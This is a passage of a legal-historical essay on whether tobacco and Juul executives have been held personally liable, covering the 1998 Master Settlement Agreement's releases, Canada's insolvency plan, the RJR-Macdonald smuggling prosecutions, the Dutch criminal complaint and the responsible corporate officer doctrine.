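So two of the accused directors did provide money that went to the plaintiffs, but they invested it in return for a financial stake rather than paying it as damages. Pritzker's share of Juul rose from about 7.5 percent in December 2022 to about 8.4 percent by the following August. The deal also helped keep the company out of bankruptcy, where its promise to pay its directors' legal bills and settlements might have been worth little. That would have given the directors a personal reason to rescue Juul, though there is no public evidence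 of how much it influenced them.

The lenders thought the insiders had gained too much from the rescue. They objected to Juul's plan to convert their notes, which they valued at $1.9 billion, into less valuable shares. They accused insiders of a plan to "plunder the Company for their own benefit", according to Mealey's *Juul, Noteholders Settle Delaware Chancery Court Debt Conversion Row* (2024), and settled in August 2024. Other investors then brought a similar suit. At a hearing in September 2025, reported in Bloomberg Government's *Juul Faces Skeptical Delaware Judge in New Bailout Challenge* (2025), the judge pressed Juul's lawyer for Delaware precedents on when shareholders may sue without first asking the board. He then argued with the investors' lawyer over how to treat the earlier litigation about the rescue. Both disputes concerned investors' losses in the rescue, not harm to people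 who used Juul's products.

Not all plaintiffs have followed the example of suing the leaders. The Delaware Courts' *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) ruled on a batch of later suits against Juul, and the plaintiffs in several of them had sued only the company.

State governments got Juul's former leaders personally bound by legal restrictions, which the federal government never achieved with a tobacco executive. In 2023 Juul agreed to pay $462 million to settle with a group of states that included Illinois and New York. The agreement's restrictions on conduct also bind the company's former directors and executives, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Over Three Years of Litigation Helps Secure Settlement Barring Juul From Marketing*.

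## The settlements and whom they released

In the Master Settlement Agreement of 1998, the states promised not to sue the executives of the big cigarette companies. This was a quarter of a century before they restricted what Juul's former leaders could do. Two earlier attempts at a national settlement had failed, and the protection for executives changed each time.

### The state lawsuits and the 1997 proposal

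Mississippi filed the first of the state lawsuits in 1994. It wanted the cigarette companies to repay what Medicaid, its program for poor people's medical care, had spent on diseases caused by smoking. The companies had beaten individual smokers for decades by arguing that the smokers had chosen to smoke. That argument was much less useful against a state, which had made no such choice. By June 1997 the industry faced 40 such lawsuits and 17 class actions, according to the Minnesota Daily's *Tobacco talks continue on small details*.

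The companies wanted a settlement that would limit smokers' claims as well as the states'. They needed Congress for this because a state attorney general can give up the state's own claims but not a smoker's. By August 1996, members of Congress were discussing a draft that offered them partial immunity in exchange for payments that could exceed $100 billion over 15 years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Draft Proposal Grants Tobacco Firms Immunity*.

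On June 20, 1997, the attorneys general and the companies announced a proposal worth $368.5 billion over 25 years. *Tobacco Industry-State Attorneys General Settlement of June 20, 1997* (1997) would have ended the state lawsuits, the class actions and all claims based on addiction. People with smoking diseases could still have sued, but only individually, and without punitive damages for anything the companies had done before the law took effect. The proposal would have capped the industry's yearly payouts in these suits at a third of its annual payment, or about $5 billion once the payments reached their full amount.

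The proposal also let companies reduce that annual payment by 80 percent of what they paid to injured people. Suppose smokers won $5 billion in a year when the industry owed $15 billion. The industry would pay the smokers $5 billion and cut its annual payment to $11 billion, for a total of $16 billion. The smokers' victories would cost it only $1 billion, and the public programs that relied on the annual payment would lose $4 billion.

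The protection for executives was in a short passage that allowed suits "only against manufacturing companies", their successors and a few others who might end up holding a company's assets. The companies would be liable for what their agents did, and those agents included their lawyers and advertising agencies. A smoker therefore couldn't have sued a chief executive, even if she could prove that he had personally lied to her. The same limit applied to future conduct, so it would also have protected people who joined the industry later. It covered only civil suits, however, and would not have stopped the federal criminal investigation.

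The negotiators may have thought they were giving up nothing with this concession. The proposal's summary of the pending lawsuits mentions manufacturers, distributors, trade associations, law firms and consultants as defendants, but no executives.

Critics focused on what the companies were getting. At a U.S. House hearing, one speaker called the limits on lawsuits "a huge payoff for the industry". Another critic, quoted in the Congressional Record of May 21, 1998, said the deal would have given the companies "de facto immunity from suit".

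The tax terms were also generous. According to the Congressional Record (1998) for May 20, a senator said the industry had agreed to pay $50 billion in punitive damages for misleading the public and marketing to children. But the proposal classified every payment as an ordinary business expense, which companies can deduct from their taxable income. At the 35 percent corporate tax rate of the time, taxpayers would have covered about a third of the cost. Business Insurance's *Senate panel criticizes tobacco settlement terms* (1997) reports that senators objected to the deduction within weeks and thought the companies were escaping liability far too cheaply.

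### The McCain bill

Congress considered several bills based on the proposal. According to the Congressional Research Service, two of them would have settled the state lawsuits without protecting the industry from class actions or addiction claims. The bill that got furthest, sponsored by Arizona Republican John McCain, passed the Senate Commerce Committee 19 to 1.

The Domestic Policy Council's *Tobacco-Settlement* (1998), part of the White House's files on the bill, includes a comparison by three health and consumer groups of a draft from May 1998. The draft capped the companies' liability at $8 billion a year, which the groups thought far too low because the Treasury estimated that smoking diseases cost the economy $130 billion a year. The draft also gave complete civil immunity to many other businesses, including shops, insurers and ingredient suppliers that dealt with the participating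 companies. Executives were not among those given immunity, and the groups wrote "No Special Relief" in the row for lawyers, agents and executives.

In eleven months the executives went from nearly complete civil protection to none. It isn't clear who wanted the change or whether the companies fought it.

Under a draft on another page in the same files, a company would have lost its liability protection if it or one of its officers was convicted of mail fraud, wire fraud, making false statements or several other crimes. Prosecutors had sent target letters to Brown & Williamson executives that spring, so one conviction might have removed the company's liability cap. A rule like this gives a company a strong reason to keep its officers honest, but an equally strong reason to pay for the best possible defense once an officer has committed a crime.

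A proposed amendment would have removed the cap and stated that the bill's liability rules did not limit the criminal liability of companies or their officers, directors and employees. On May 21, the Senate refused to set the amendment aside. By then the companies had withdrawn their support for the bill. President Clinton said they spent about $40 million on advertising against it. The bill died in the Senate on June 17.

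A month later a New York appeals court gave the industry some of what it had wanted from Congress. The court threw out class actions accusing the companies of hiding nicotine's addictiveness, because each smoker would have to prove that he was addicted and had relied on the deception. The judges nevertheless said they shared the plaintiffs' concern that wrongdoing "should not go unpunished simply because defendants harmed so many people".

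### What the Master Settlement Agreement released

Philip Morris, R.J. Reynolds, Brown & Williamson and Lorillard signed the *Master Settlement Agreement* with the remaining states on November 23, 1998. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota had already settled separately. The attorneys general didn't need Congress this time, because they weren't trying to give up smokers' personal claims.

The agreement depends on a release, a clause in which the suing side gives up claims against specified groups of people and firms. The "Released Parties" are the companies that signed, their affiliates, and many people and firms connected to them, including officers, directors, employees, attorneys, insurers, advertising agencies, public relations firms and trade associations. An executive didn't have to pay or admit anything to benefit. If a state's lawsuit had named him as a defendant, he only had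 to give up his own claims against the state over the case.

The list doesn't mention former officers, but it almost certainly covers retired presidents such as Joseph Cullman, since a release for past conduct would make little sense if it left out the people who had been in charge. It also covers the heirs and executors of everyone listed.

**The claims released** are very broad for past conduct. The states gave up any civil claim, including claims for punitive damages and civil penalties, related to the sale, advertising or health effects of tobacco, or to "research, statements, or warnings" about it. For conduct after the signing, they gave up only claims for money connected with the use of, or exposure to, ordinary tobacco products. A state could still ask a court to stop a new deception. It could perhaps also fine an executive for it, because the part about future conduct doesn't mention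 advertising or statements.

Section XII contains the release and a promise never to sue anyone on the list over a released claim. The release also covers claims the states didn't know they had, and the agreement sets aside the rule in some states that a general release doesn't extend to such claims. This mattered more than usual in November 1998 because the attorneys general were giving up claims against people whose conduct was still coming to light. The companies had lost their fight to keep about 39,000 documents secret only that April.

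The parties giving up claims include the states and their agencies. They also include cities, counties, public hospitals and anyone suing on behalf of the general public, as far as the attorneys general had the power to bind them.

If a court decided that a state had no power to release a claim, such as a county's, the state would bear the cost. Suppose a county sued a former president of Philip Morris over its hospital costs and won $50 million. Once the judgment was paid, Philip Morris could subtract $50 million from what it owed the state, provided the former president had properly defended the case. The state therefore had a good reason to discourage such lawsuits.

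The agreement did not release anyone from criminal liability. It defines claims as civil, and section XII says the states do not waive any criminal liability under federal, state or local law. A state prosecutor could still have charged a tobacco executive with fraud after the signing, if the time limit for bringing charges had not run out, but none is known to have done so.

Smokers could still bring their own lawsuits too. The release covers people seeking relief for the public but not those seeking it for "separate and distinct injuries", so a widow in Ohio could still sue Philip Morris and its president over her husband's death. The federal government hadn't signed the settlement, so it was free to sue both companies and executives in 1999.

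### Who paid

The companies agreed to pay the states about $206 billion over the first 25 years, and the annual payments continue indefinitely. The payments rise with inflation and fall if cigarette sales fall. The four companies split the main annual payment according to how many cigarettes each shipped in the previous year, regardless of how much each lied in the past.

A payment linked to sales works much like a cigarette tax, since companies can pass it on to smokers. The 1997 proposal openly required this so that higher prices would discourage young people from smoking. A senator said its payments of $15 billion a year would cost smokers about 62 cents a pack. Americans were then buying about 24 billion packs a year, so an extra 62 cents a pack would raise almost exactly $15 billion. The senator's estimate was therefore based on smokers paying the full amount.

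The 1998 agreement had no such requirement, but Philip Morris and R.J. Reynolds raised their wholesale prices anyway, by 45 cents a pack on the day of the signing. A large price rise would normally have helped smaller companies that hadn't signed and could sell more cheaply. The agreement protected the signers by reducing their payments if they lost market share to these companies because of the deal. A state could avoid the reduction by passing and enforcing a law that made the companies that hadn't signed put money aside for possible claims.

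Smokers therefore bore much of the cost, including many who had been deceived. Shareholders bore some too, because higher prices reduced sales. As punishment for a fraud, this was unfair to smokers, though the higher prices probably saved many lives by discouraging smoking. The agreement also gave the states an awkward financial interest in cigarette sales. The executives who had approved the false statements owed nothing under the agreement.

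### What the states got

The states got limits on marketing as well as money. The companies had to take down their billboards and stop using cartoons such as Joe Camel. They could no longer pay to have their cigarettes appear in films, or use a cigarette brand to sponsor concerts or team sports. They could still use human figures such as the Marlboro Man, which the 1997 proposal would have banned. The new agreement also left out the proposal's large penalties for failing to reduce youth smoking and its clear authority for the FDA to regulate cigarettes.

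The agreement dissolved the Tobacco Institute and the Council for Tobacco Research, and it prohibited the companies from agreeing to suppress research and from materially misrepresenting the health effects of tobacco. But the ban on misrepresentations let the states challenge existing advertising claims only if those claims were already unlawful. No court prohibited terms such as "light" across the industry until Judge Kessler's 2006 order.

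The public document archive may have been the most valuable gain for anyone studying the executives. The companies had to post documents from the state lawsuits on public websites, with an index and search tools, and the University of California, San Francisco later collected them in its own library. Although the states had promised not to sue the executives, historians, smokers and federal lawyers could now read the executives' letters.

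However, the agreement also restricted how the states' new anti-smoking foundation could use this evidence. The foundation could not spend its public education money on personal attacks on, or vilification of, any person or company. An advertisement could point out that cigarettes kill, but one attacking Cullman by name would have been risky. Lorillard later accused the foundation of breaking this rule with its "truth" advertisements, but the Delaware Supreme Court ruled for the foundation in 2006.

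The agreement required very little of executives personally. Each company had to choose a senior manager to look for ways to reduce youth smoking, but the manager faced no penalty if the company found none.

### Canada's plan

Canada's settlement gave tobacco directors more protection than the American one. In 2015 a Quebec judge ordered the country's three main cigarette companies, Imperial Tobacco Canada, JTI-Macdonald, and Rothmans, Benson & Hedges, to compensate smokers in two class actions. An appeals court largely upheld the judgment on March 1, 2019. By then the companies owed 13.7 billion Canadian dollars, including interest. They couldn't pay it, and all three sought protection from their creditors within weeks. Every province was also suing them over health costs.

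A court-appointed mediator spent years working on a settlement of all these claims. Chief Justice Morawetz approved it in *Imperial Tobacco Canada Limited* (Ontario Superior Court of Justice, 2025), and payments of billions of dollars began late that August, according to Davies' *Historic tobacco industry CCAA plans implemented* (2025). The companies must pay 32.5 billion Canadian dollars to settle claims of roughly a trillion.

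About three quarters of the money goes to provinces and territories, and about a fifth to individual smokers and their families. A Quebec smoker with lung cancer can receive up to 100,000 dollars, and one elsewhere in Canada up to 60,000, according to Deloitte Restructuring's *Eighteenth Report of the Monitor* (2024). Another billion dollars goes to a foundation for research on diagnosing and treating diseases caused by smoking. *Sanction Hearing* (2025) reports that the Canadian Cancer Society and the Heart and Stroke Foundation raised concerns on the last day of the approval hearing. Heart and Stroke objected that the new foundation's scope was too narrow.

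The companies in the Canadian plan estimated they could pay about 12.5 billion dollars at the start. They then pay 85 percent of their after-tax profit each year, falling in steps to 70 percent, until they have paid the full amount. This should take about twenty years. Unlike a charge on each pack, a share of profit doesn't make it more expensive to sell another cigarette, so companies have less reason to raise prices. The plan therefore probably puts more of the cost on shareholders, although most of the money still comes from people who go on smoking.

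In October 2024, Imperial Tobacco Canada (2024) accurately described the protection it would get as "a full and comprehensive release". The plan releases tobacco claims against the companies, their foreign parents and affiliates, and any director of these companies, expressly including claims of misrepresentation and fraud. It also releases the people the companies have promised to indemnify, who would normally include officers. Canadian governments had already accepted similar terms in a 2008 agreement with Imperial about smuggled cigarettes. That agreement, reproduced in *Imperial Tobacco Canada Ltd Comprehensive Agreement* (2023), released current and former officers, directors and employees, as well as outside lawyers.

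Under section 5.1(2) of the Canadian insolvency statute, a plan like this may not cancel creditors' claims that directors misled them or acted wrongfully. The negotiators therefore required the claimants to sign separate contracts giving up those claims, and the plan couldn't take effect until they had. A court-appointed lawyer represented smokers outside the Quebec cases, so most of them presumably never signed anything themselves. The court also permanently barred anyone from suing over a released claim.

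The biggest difference from the American agreement is that the Canadian release prevents a widow in Ontario from suing a cigarette company's president, which a widow in Ohio can still do, at least in theory. In 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court refused to let a bankruptcy plan impose a comparable release for the family that owned Purdue Pharma.

Morawetz approved the releases partly because the case "could not proceed without the officers and directors". That is a good reason to protect the people who ran the companies between 2019 and 2025, but a poor one to protect someone who misled smokers in the 1970s and retired long before the case began. But Morawetz thought he could only accept or reject the releases as written, and rejecting them would probably have bankrupted the companies.

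### Whether the states should have released the executives

The best argument for the American release is based on indemnification. If the states had settled with Philip Morris but kept the right to sue its president, the company might have had to pay his legal fees and any settlement on top of what it was already paying the states. No company would willingly pay twice, and Philip Morris might also have had to cover claims against its lawyers and advertising agencies, which explains why the list of released parties is so long.

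By settling, the states also got terms they might never have won in court. The companies waived any argument that the marketing limits violated the Constitution. That waiver proved important because in 2001 the Supreme Court struck down most of Massachusetts's own restrictions on outdoor cigarette advertising. The collapse of the McCain bill had shown how easily a more ambitious deal could fail. The states had also shown little interest in bringing the claims against executives that they gave up.

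But the states' claims were potentially stronger than anyone else's. Consumer protection laws generally let an attorney general sue people who took part in a deception, usually without having to prove that consumers relied on it, a requirement that defeated many smokers' lawsuits. The release therefore ended some of the strongest civil claims against executives and left only the much weaker claims of smokers.

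The agreement didn't affect criminal liability, and prison is a stronger deterrent than a civil penalty that an employer might pay, so some critics seem wrong to say that the release gave up the country's main deterrent. Federal prosecutors closed their case for other reasons, and the Justice Department then chose not to sue any executives. If the states had kept their claims, they might well have decided not to sue them either.

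The argument from indemnification is also incomplete, because companies generally can't indemnify an officer who knowingly defrauded customers. The states could therefore have kept the right to sue any executive who had deliberately deceived the public. This would have cost the companies little beyond the executive's legal fees, since their own liability to the states was already settled. There is no public sign that the states asked to keep this right, though the companies would probably have resisted, because a finding that a company's president had lied would have helped every smoker with a case pending against it.

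Such exceptions are not unusual. When the Canadian bus maker Lion Electric became insolvent, it announced that it wanted a release for its directors and officers that excluded fraud, willful misconduct and anything its insurance would cover, according to Mondaq. Its former auditors and underwriters, who were involved in class actions over the company, objected to the removal of an exception from the proposed release.

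## Tobacco executives charged with smuggling, and attempts to charge them over deaths

In 2008, Canadian governments released Imperial's executives from claims over smuggled cigarettes while still prosecuting executives of a smaller rival, RJR-Macdonald, over the same trade. One of that company's salesmen had already gone to prison in the United States. So the law could treat tobacco managers as criminals, at least for a crime much narrower than decades of deception about health.

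### Northern Brands and Leslie Thompson

Canada raised its cigarette taxes steeply in the late 1980s and early 1990s to discourage smoking. Exports were exempt, so Canadian tobacco companies shipped billions of cigarettes to the United States, where hardly anyone smoked Canadian brands. Smugglers then carried them back, mostly through the Akwesasne Mohawk reserve on the border.

RJR-Macdonald, the Canadian affiliate of R.J. Reynolds, came late to this business and pursued it aggressively. In December 1992 it arranged to have an American company, Northern Brands International, created to handle its US sales. Northern Brands had two employees and a secretary. Yet it brought in 63 percent of RJR-Macdonald's net profit in 1993, according to *Tobacco insider talks*, an investigation by the Montreal newspaper The Gazette.

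In December 1998 Northern Brands pleaded guilty in federal court in New York State. It admitted helping distributors evade $2.5 million in US excise taxes and agreed to pay $15 million. The authorities called this the first conviction of a tobacco company for complicity in international cigarette smuggling, according to the New York Times' *RJR Subsidiary Pleads Guilty To Smuggling* (1998). More than 20 people had already pleaded guilty in the same investigation.

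US customs agents arrested Leslie Thompson, the sales director and one of the two employees, in February 1999. He told The Gazette that a company lawyer had earlier promised him, "We will stand behind you." Eight days after his arrest, another lawyer came to his cell to say that the company would not support a trial. The parent company's chief executive hinted to shareholders that Thompson was a rogue. A month later Thompson pleaded guilty to laundering $72 million and agreed to a seven-year sentence. The judge apparently gave him a little less, since the Los Angeles Times' *Canada Sues RJR, Alleging Smuggling* reports nearly six years, although the Center for Public Integrity, an investigative news organization, reports four.

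### The charges against Thompson's superiors

In 2003 the Canadian police charged RJR-Macdonald, several related companies and eight current or former executives. The executives included Edward Lang, RJR-Macdonald's former chief executive, and Stanley Smith, the vice president of sales and Thompson's boss. Each of the eight faced at least one count of fraud and one of conspiracy, each carrying up to ten years in prison. Officials said the scheme had cost Canadian governments more than $800 million in taxes, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco in Canada Fraud Case*. The inspector in charge promised that senior executives would not be able to hide behind a "corporate veil". Lang's lawyer said his client was innocent and called the prosecution political.

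Seven years later the case ended in a deal with the companies. RJR-Macdonald, which Japan Tobacco had bought and renamed JTI-Macdonald, pleaded guilty to helping people sell or possess unstamped tobacco and paid 150 million Canadian dollars. JTI-Macdonald Corp. (2010) called this a "regulatory offence". Northern Brands pleaded guilty to criminal conspiracy and was fined 75 million. R.J. Reynolds paid another 325 million to settle civil claims, according to the Government of Canada's *Comprehensive settlement agreements with tobacco companies* (2010).

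The prosecution dropped its case against Lang and six other executives, according to the Non-Smokers' Rights Association's *Tobacco-Related Litigation in Canada* (2011). Smith is not among the seven. The Center for Public Integrity reported in 2008 that courts had convicted two former RJR-Macdonald executives. One was Thompson, and the other was most likely Smith.

Lang's escape is the most striking, because Northern Brands pleaded guilty on the basis that he had known about the crime. In the facts it agreed with prosecutors, the company admitted that it had arranged, with his "knowledge and approval", to supply smugglers, and called him a "directing mind" of Northern Brands (*Exhibit 10.2*, Ortved and Cameron, 2010). Lang hadn't signed this document, no court had tested it, and a company that is paying to end a case has little reason to protect a former chief executive. But the Canadian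 governments' agreement with Reynolds also released former officers from civil claims and barred the governments from citing the guilty pleas or agreed facts against those officers in any civil or regulatory case.

Imperial's leaders did even better, because the company's 2008 plea deal protected executives from criminal prosecution as well as civil claims, according to the Center for Public Integrity. Imperial pleaded guilty to a single count and paid a fine of 200 million Canadian dollars. Another company, Rothmans, Benson & Hedges, also pleaded guilty to a single count that year, paid 100 million, and won the same protection for its executives. In a 1993 letter, Imperial's president, Don Brown, had told an executive of its parent group that Imperial would export more and more of the cigarettes it sold to Canadians, and that smugglers would bring them back. Prosecutors would still have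 had to prove that he helped the smugglers, but the letter shows that he knew about the smuggling, and very few of the health documents show so plainly what a company president knew.

### What the smuggling prosecutors had

In a smuggling case, prosecutors had to answer a simple question, which was whether a pack of cigarettes carried the right tax stamp. They didn't have to prove what Thompson privately believed about science, whereas the perjury case against the seven chief executives had depended on proving what those executives believed.

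Documents obtained by The Gazette also show that Northern Brands asked RJR-Macdonald's permission for each sale, weekly and sometimes daily, and Thompson said that Smith signed off on the requests. This would be very strong evidence of an executive's personal participation. The records were also fairly recent when Northern Brands pleaded guilty, only two years after the end of the conspiracy it later admitted in Canada.

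The smuggling prosecutors' biggest advantage was probably their witnesses. Smugglers and distributors had committed obvious crimes and faced prison, so they had good reasons to plead guilty and talk. Thompson then gave the Canadian police a long account of the business, and they charged several of his former superiors. Prosecutors could work their way up from the smugglers to Thompson and then to his bosses. The task force investigating the health deception couldn't do the same, because the industry's scientists had little reason to fear prison.

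The smuggling evidence had weaknesses, though. Thompson was awaiting sentence when he spoke to The Gazette, so he had an interest in spreading the blame. He also said that lawyers had assured him the business was a legal gray area, a claim his bosses could have used in their defense. Northern Brands's later admissions support his main claim, that management had directed the trade. Even so, Canada let a chief executive go seven years after charging him.

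Tobacco companies still pay large penalties for narrow offenses such as breaking sanctions. British American Tobacco agreed in 2023 to pay more than $629 million over sales to North Korea that violated US sanctions, according to Think Global Health, and one of its subsidiaries pleaded guilty to conspiracy. Stempel reported for Reuters that the Justice Department told a court in 2026 that the parent company had "fully complied" with its agreement to avoid prosecution. Prosecutors do not appear to have charged any of the company's executives.

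### The Dutch complaint

None of these cases concerned deaths from smoking. In 2016 Bénédicte Ficq, a Dutch criminal lawyer, asked prosecutors to charge the tobacco industry over those deaths. She acted for a youth smoking prevention foundation and two patients: Anne Marie van Veen, who had lung cancer, and Lia Breed. Hospitals and cancer charities supported them.

The complaint accused Philip Morris International, British American Tobacco, Japan Tobacco International and Imperial Tobacco Benelux of attempted murder. It proposed attempted manslaughter, attempted premeditated assault and attempted premeditated injury to health as alternative charges. It also accused the companies of forgery, alleging that cigarette packs had for years understated how much tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide the cigarettes gave off, according to DutchNews' *Big tobacco court case won’t happen; no grounds for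 prosecution* (2018).

Charging attempted crimes was clever, because prosecutors can prove an attempt without tracing anyone's death to a particular cigarette. An attempt does require intent, but Dutch courts treat a person who knowingly accepts a considerable chance of a result as having intended it, so the complainants didn't have to show that anybody wanted smokers to die. The complaint named companies, but Dutch law also allows prosecutors to charge the people who directed a company's crime.

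Kool, a Dutch criminal law scholar, asked both whether the law offered any ground for a prosecution and whether prosecuting would be in the public interest. Prosecutors refused the case in February 2018 on the legal question, without reaching the public interest, saying a conviction was "not possible within the current regulations and parameters". Their reasons included smokers' freedom of choice and acceptance of the risk, according to Tobacco in Australia, a reference work on tobacco control. British American Tobacco's Dutch branch welcomed the decision and said its products complied with every applicable law, according to Skipr's *tabaksindustrie niet strafrechtelijk vervolgd*.

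Ficq then asked the Court of Appeal in The Hague to order a prosecution, which Dutch law allows people with a direct interest to do. In December 2018 the court ruled that only seven of the dozens of complainants had a specific enough interest. It also rejected the case on its substance.

The court reasoned that the companies made and tested their cigarettes under strict Dutch and European rules, and that European law prevented the Netherlands from banning the trade as long as they followed those rules. It said that only legislators could take such a radical step and that the complainants were "at the wrong address", having put "a societal problem regarding public health in the framework of criminal law", according to a translation in Tobacco Control Laws' *Dutch Youth Smoking Prevention Foundation, van Veen, Breed v. PMI, BAT, JTI* (2018).

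This is a good answer to the claim that selling cigarettes is attempted murder. It is a less convincing answer to the forgery charge, because a company can follow the official testing method and still design a cigarette to do misleadingly well in the test. But forgery is not easy to prove against a company that prints the official test result.

After the Dutch complaint, people in 17 other countries reportedly expressed interest in similar charges, and campaigners and lawyers met in Geneva in 2017 to discuss the approach. France's National Committee against Tobacco also filed a criminal complaint, alleging that manufacturers had endangered lives by putting tiny holes in cigarette filters. The holes dilute the smoke in a testing machine, but smokers often cover them with their fingers or lips. Endangerment, like attempt, requires no proof of an identified death. No trial appears to have followed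 in any of these countries.

### Whether selling or lying about cigarettes could be homicide

American campaigners have proposed going further by charging executives with a completed crime. In *Criminal Liability and Human Rights Violations*, Action on Smoking and Health argues that making, marketing and selling cigarettes while knowing the harm they do is grounds for a charge of manslaughter or criminally negligent homicide. According to the O'Neill Institute, a health law center at Georgetown University, involuntary manslaughter requires that the defendant's actions caused a death, that he acted recklessly or with disregard for human life, and that he knew, or had reason to know, that his conduct threatened others.

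One attraction is obvious after the failure of the federal investigation. A prosecutor wouldn't have to prove specific intent to deceive anybody. The delay between smoking and disease would also matter less, because homicide isn't complete until the victim dies, and any time limit normally starts then. (An old common law rule required the death to come within a year and a day of the act, which would have ended any tobacco case, but most states have abandoned it.)

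**Knowledge** is now easy to prove. *Tobacco industry now openly admits* (Quintana and Roa, 2019) points out that Philip Morris and British American Tobacco acknowledge the dangers of cigarettes on their websites, partly to promote e-cigarettes and similar products as safer. A chief executive today could not plausibly say that he didn't know, but these admissions also make it harder to argue that he is deceiving anyone. Knowledge is hardest to prove for the executives who lied most, and most of them are dead.

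The **conduct** must be the defendant's own. For an executive, that might mean approving a false advertisement or a plan to sell to teenagers. Running a cigarette company in the ordinary way is a much weaker basis for a charge, and the O'Neill Institute accepts that the strongest cases would involve fraudulent marketing.

Causation poses two problems. The medical one is proving that smoking caused a particular person's cancer. *A Legal and Epidemiological Consideration of the Causal Relationship* (Jung, 2021) explains that in civil suits this burden has fallen on the injured smokers. Suppose smokers like the victim get lung cancer at 20 times the rate of people who never smoked. Then about 19 of every 20 such cancers would not have happened without smoking, so the probability that smoking caused this victim's cancer is roughly 95 percent. Medical details could raise that further. If smoking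 only doubles the risk of a disease, the same calculation gives 50 percent, which is far too low for a criminal conviction. A prosecutor would therefore choose a victim who smoked heavily and had lung cancer.

The other, much harder problem is connecting that death to one manager. A man who smoked from 1955 to 1995 may have bought several brands from companies that had a dozen presidents between them. To convict one of those presidents, the prosecutor would ordinarily have to prove that the man would have lived longer if that president had behaved differently. If the president's crime was lying on television in 1971, that means proving the man would have quit had he heard the truth. Plaintiffs in the civil suits had the same problem proving reliance, but a prosecutor would have to prove it beyond a reasonable doubt. As a matter of evidence, the homicide theory seems weakest to me here.

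A civil jury found that Philip Morris had deceived Jesse Williams, an Oregon smoker who died of lung cancer. In 2006 the Oregon Supreme Court wrote that the company's actions "would constitute at least second-degree manslaughter" under current law, a remark the O'Neill Institute relies on. The court was deciding whether the punitive damages were excessive, so it compared them with the criminal penalties for similar conduct. It was not trying anyone for manslaughter, and its remark was about the company rather than any executive. The US Supreme Court set the judgment aside in 2007 for a different reason, and the Oregon court upheld the award again the next year.

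The strongest legal objection, which persuaded the court in The Hague, is that manslaughter requires an unjustified risk, and legislatures have decided to allow cigarettes, tax them and dictate their warnings. In the United States, the 2009 law that gave the FDA authority over tobacco also forbids it to ban all cigarettes. A prosecutor who treated every sale as a potential homicide would be imposing the ban that Congress had ruled out. The O'Neill Institute replies that putting the required warning on a pack doesn't excuse manslaughter. That is right about an executive who lied, because permission to sell a dangerous product doesn't include permission to deceive people about it, but it is much less convincing about one who sold cigarettes honestly and legally.

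The objection that smokers chose to smoke is weaker than it looks. The O'Neill Institute notes that a victim's carelessness is generally no defense to manslaughter. Some courts hold that a victim's free and informed decision breaks the chain of causation. In 2007 Britain's highest court quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, because the victim had chosen to inject himself. But a smoker who started at fourteen, became addicted and believed the industry's denials didn't make a free and informed decision. The objection is stronger for an adult who started in 2015.

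People also need fair notice of what is criminal. A manager should be able to find out whether his job is a crime before he takes it. The O'Neill Institute concedes that convicting someone for marketing a product long accepted as legal may seem unfair, but it wrongly dismisses such worries as "superficial or secondary". Lack of notice is a weak objection to a prosecution for lying, which everyone knew could be criminal, and a legislature can answer it for other conduct by writing a new offense. Queensland did this in 2024, when it made a company's executive officers criminally liable if the company's employees supply smoking products to children, according to *Protecting children from tobacco products in retail environments*.

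Supporters also argue that the alternatives have failed. Action on Smoking and Health says civil suits haven't been enough to change the industry's behavior. A 2022 article in the journal *Tobacco Control* argues that companies easily pay the damages and go back to business, according to Tobacco Reporter's *Campaigners Urge Criminal Charges* (2022). A criminal case could send executives to prison or even dissolve a company, and it might get around a legislature that lacks the will to act. The article says the Dutch complaint succeeded in educating the public, although it never reached trial.

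But the Dutch court objected precisely to going around the legislature. The article's suggestion that criminal cases might expose more documents is also doubtful, at least in the United States, where civil suits made the industry's files public and grand jury secrecy kept the criminal investigation's evidence hidden.

### Article 19 of the tobacco treaty

Campaigners have some support in international law. Article 19 of the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control tells member countries to consider new laws, or to promote existing ones, to "deal with criminal and civil liability, including compensation where appropriate". It also asks them to share information and help one another with legal proceedings. Romeo-Stuppy, Dorado and colleagues (2020) emphasize in *WHO FCTC Article 19* that the industry has far more money and experience in court than many governments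 do, so that help could matter.

But a country can comply by considering a law and deciding against it. The article doesn't mention executives or define any crime. The United States has signed the treaty but not ratified it. The member countries' conference in Geneva in November 2025 could encourage governments to do more about liability, but it could not create a criminal offense. A prosecutor who wants to charge a tobacco executive over a smoker's death still needs a national law that covers it.

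## Executives convicted over other hidden dangers

The responsible corporate officer doctrine lets American prosecutors convict some managers without proving intent or knowledge. It comes from two Supreme Court cases, one about mislabeled drugs and the other about rodents in a warehouse.

### What the prosecutor has to prove

Joseph Dotterweich was president and general manager of Buffalo Pharmacal, which bought drugs from manufacturers, put its own label on them and shipped them to other states. Prosecutors charged him and the company over two shipments of misbranded drugs and one of an adulterated drug. The jury convicted Dotterweich but couldn't agree about the company. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld his conviction anyway, by five votes to four, in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943).

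Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that a company can act only through individuals. If the law punished only companies, he thought, the fines would become what a House committee had called a "license fee" for illegal business. He accepted that the law would be hard on people who did not know they were doing wrong. But Congress had chosen to put that hardship on those who could at least find out about a danger, rather than on consumers, who were "wholly helpless". Technologies with hidden harms pose a very similar problem. Frankfurter declined to say which employees the law covered and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries.

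John Park's case clarified the rule. He was president of Acme Markets, a grocery chain with 874 stores and about 36,000 employees. In April 1970 the FDA wrote to him about unsanitary conditions in Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. In late 1971 it found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse, and in January 1972 it wrote to him again. Inspectors who returned in March saw improvements but still found rodent-contaminated food.

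Acme pleaded guilty, and Park went to trial. He testified that he had left sanitation to "dependable subordinates" and could have done nothing more constructive. On cross-examination, he admitted that largely the same people were responsible for both warehouses and that the system "wasn't working perfectly". The jury convicted him on all five counts, and the judge fined him $50 for each.

In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Park's conviction. Under that ruling, a prosecutor must prove that a violation occurred, that the defendant's position gave him the responsibility and authority to prevent it or promptly correct it, and that he failed to do so. A job title alone isn't enough, but the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the defendant took part in the violation, knew about it or meant to deceive anyone.

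The defendant can argue that he was powerless to prevent the violation. If he offers some evidence of this, the prosecutor must prove beyond a reasonable doubt that he did have the power. The 1970 letter weakened Park's defense because it suggested that he had kept trusting a system he had reason to doubt.

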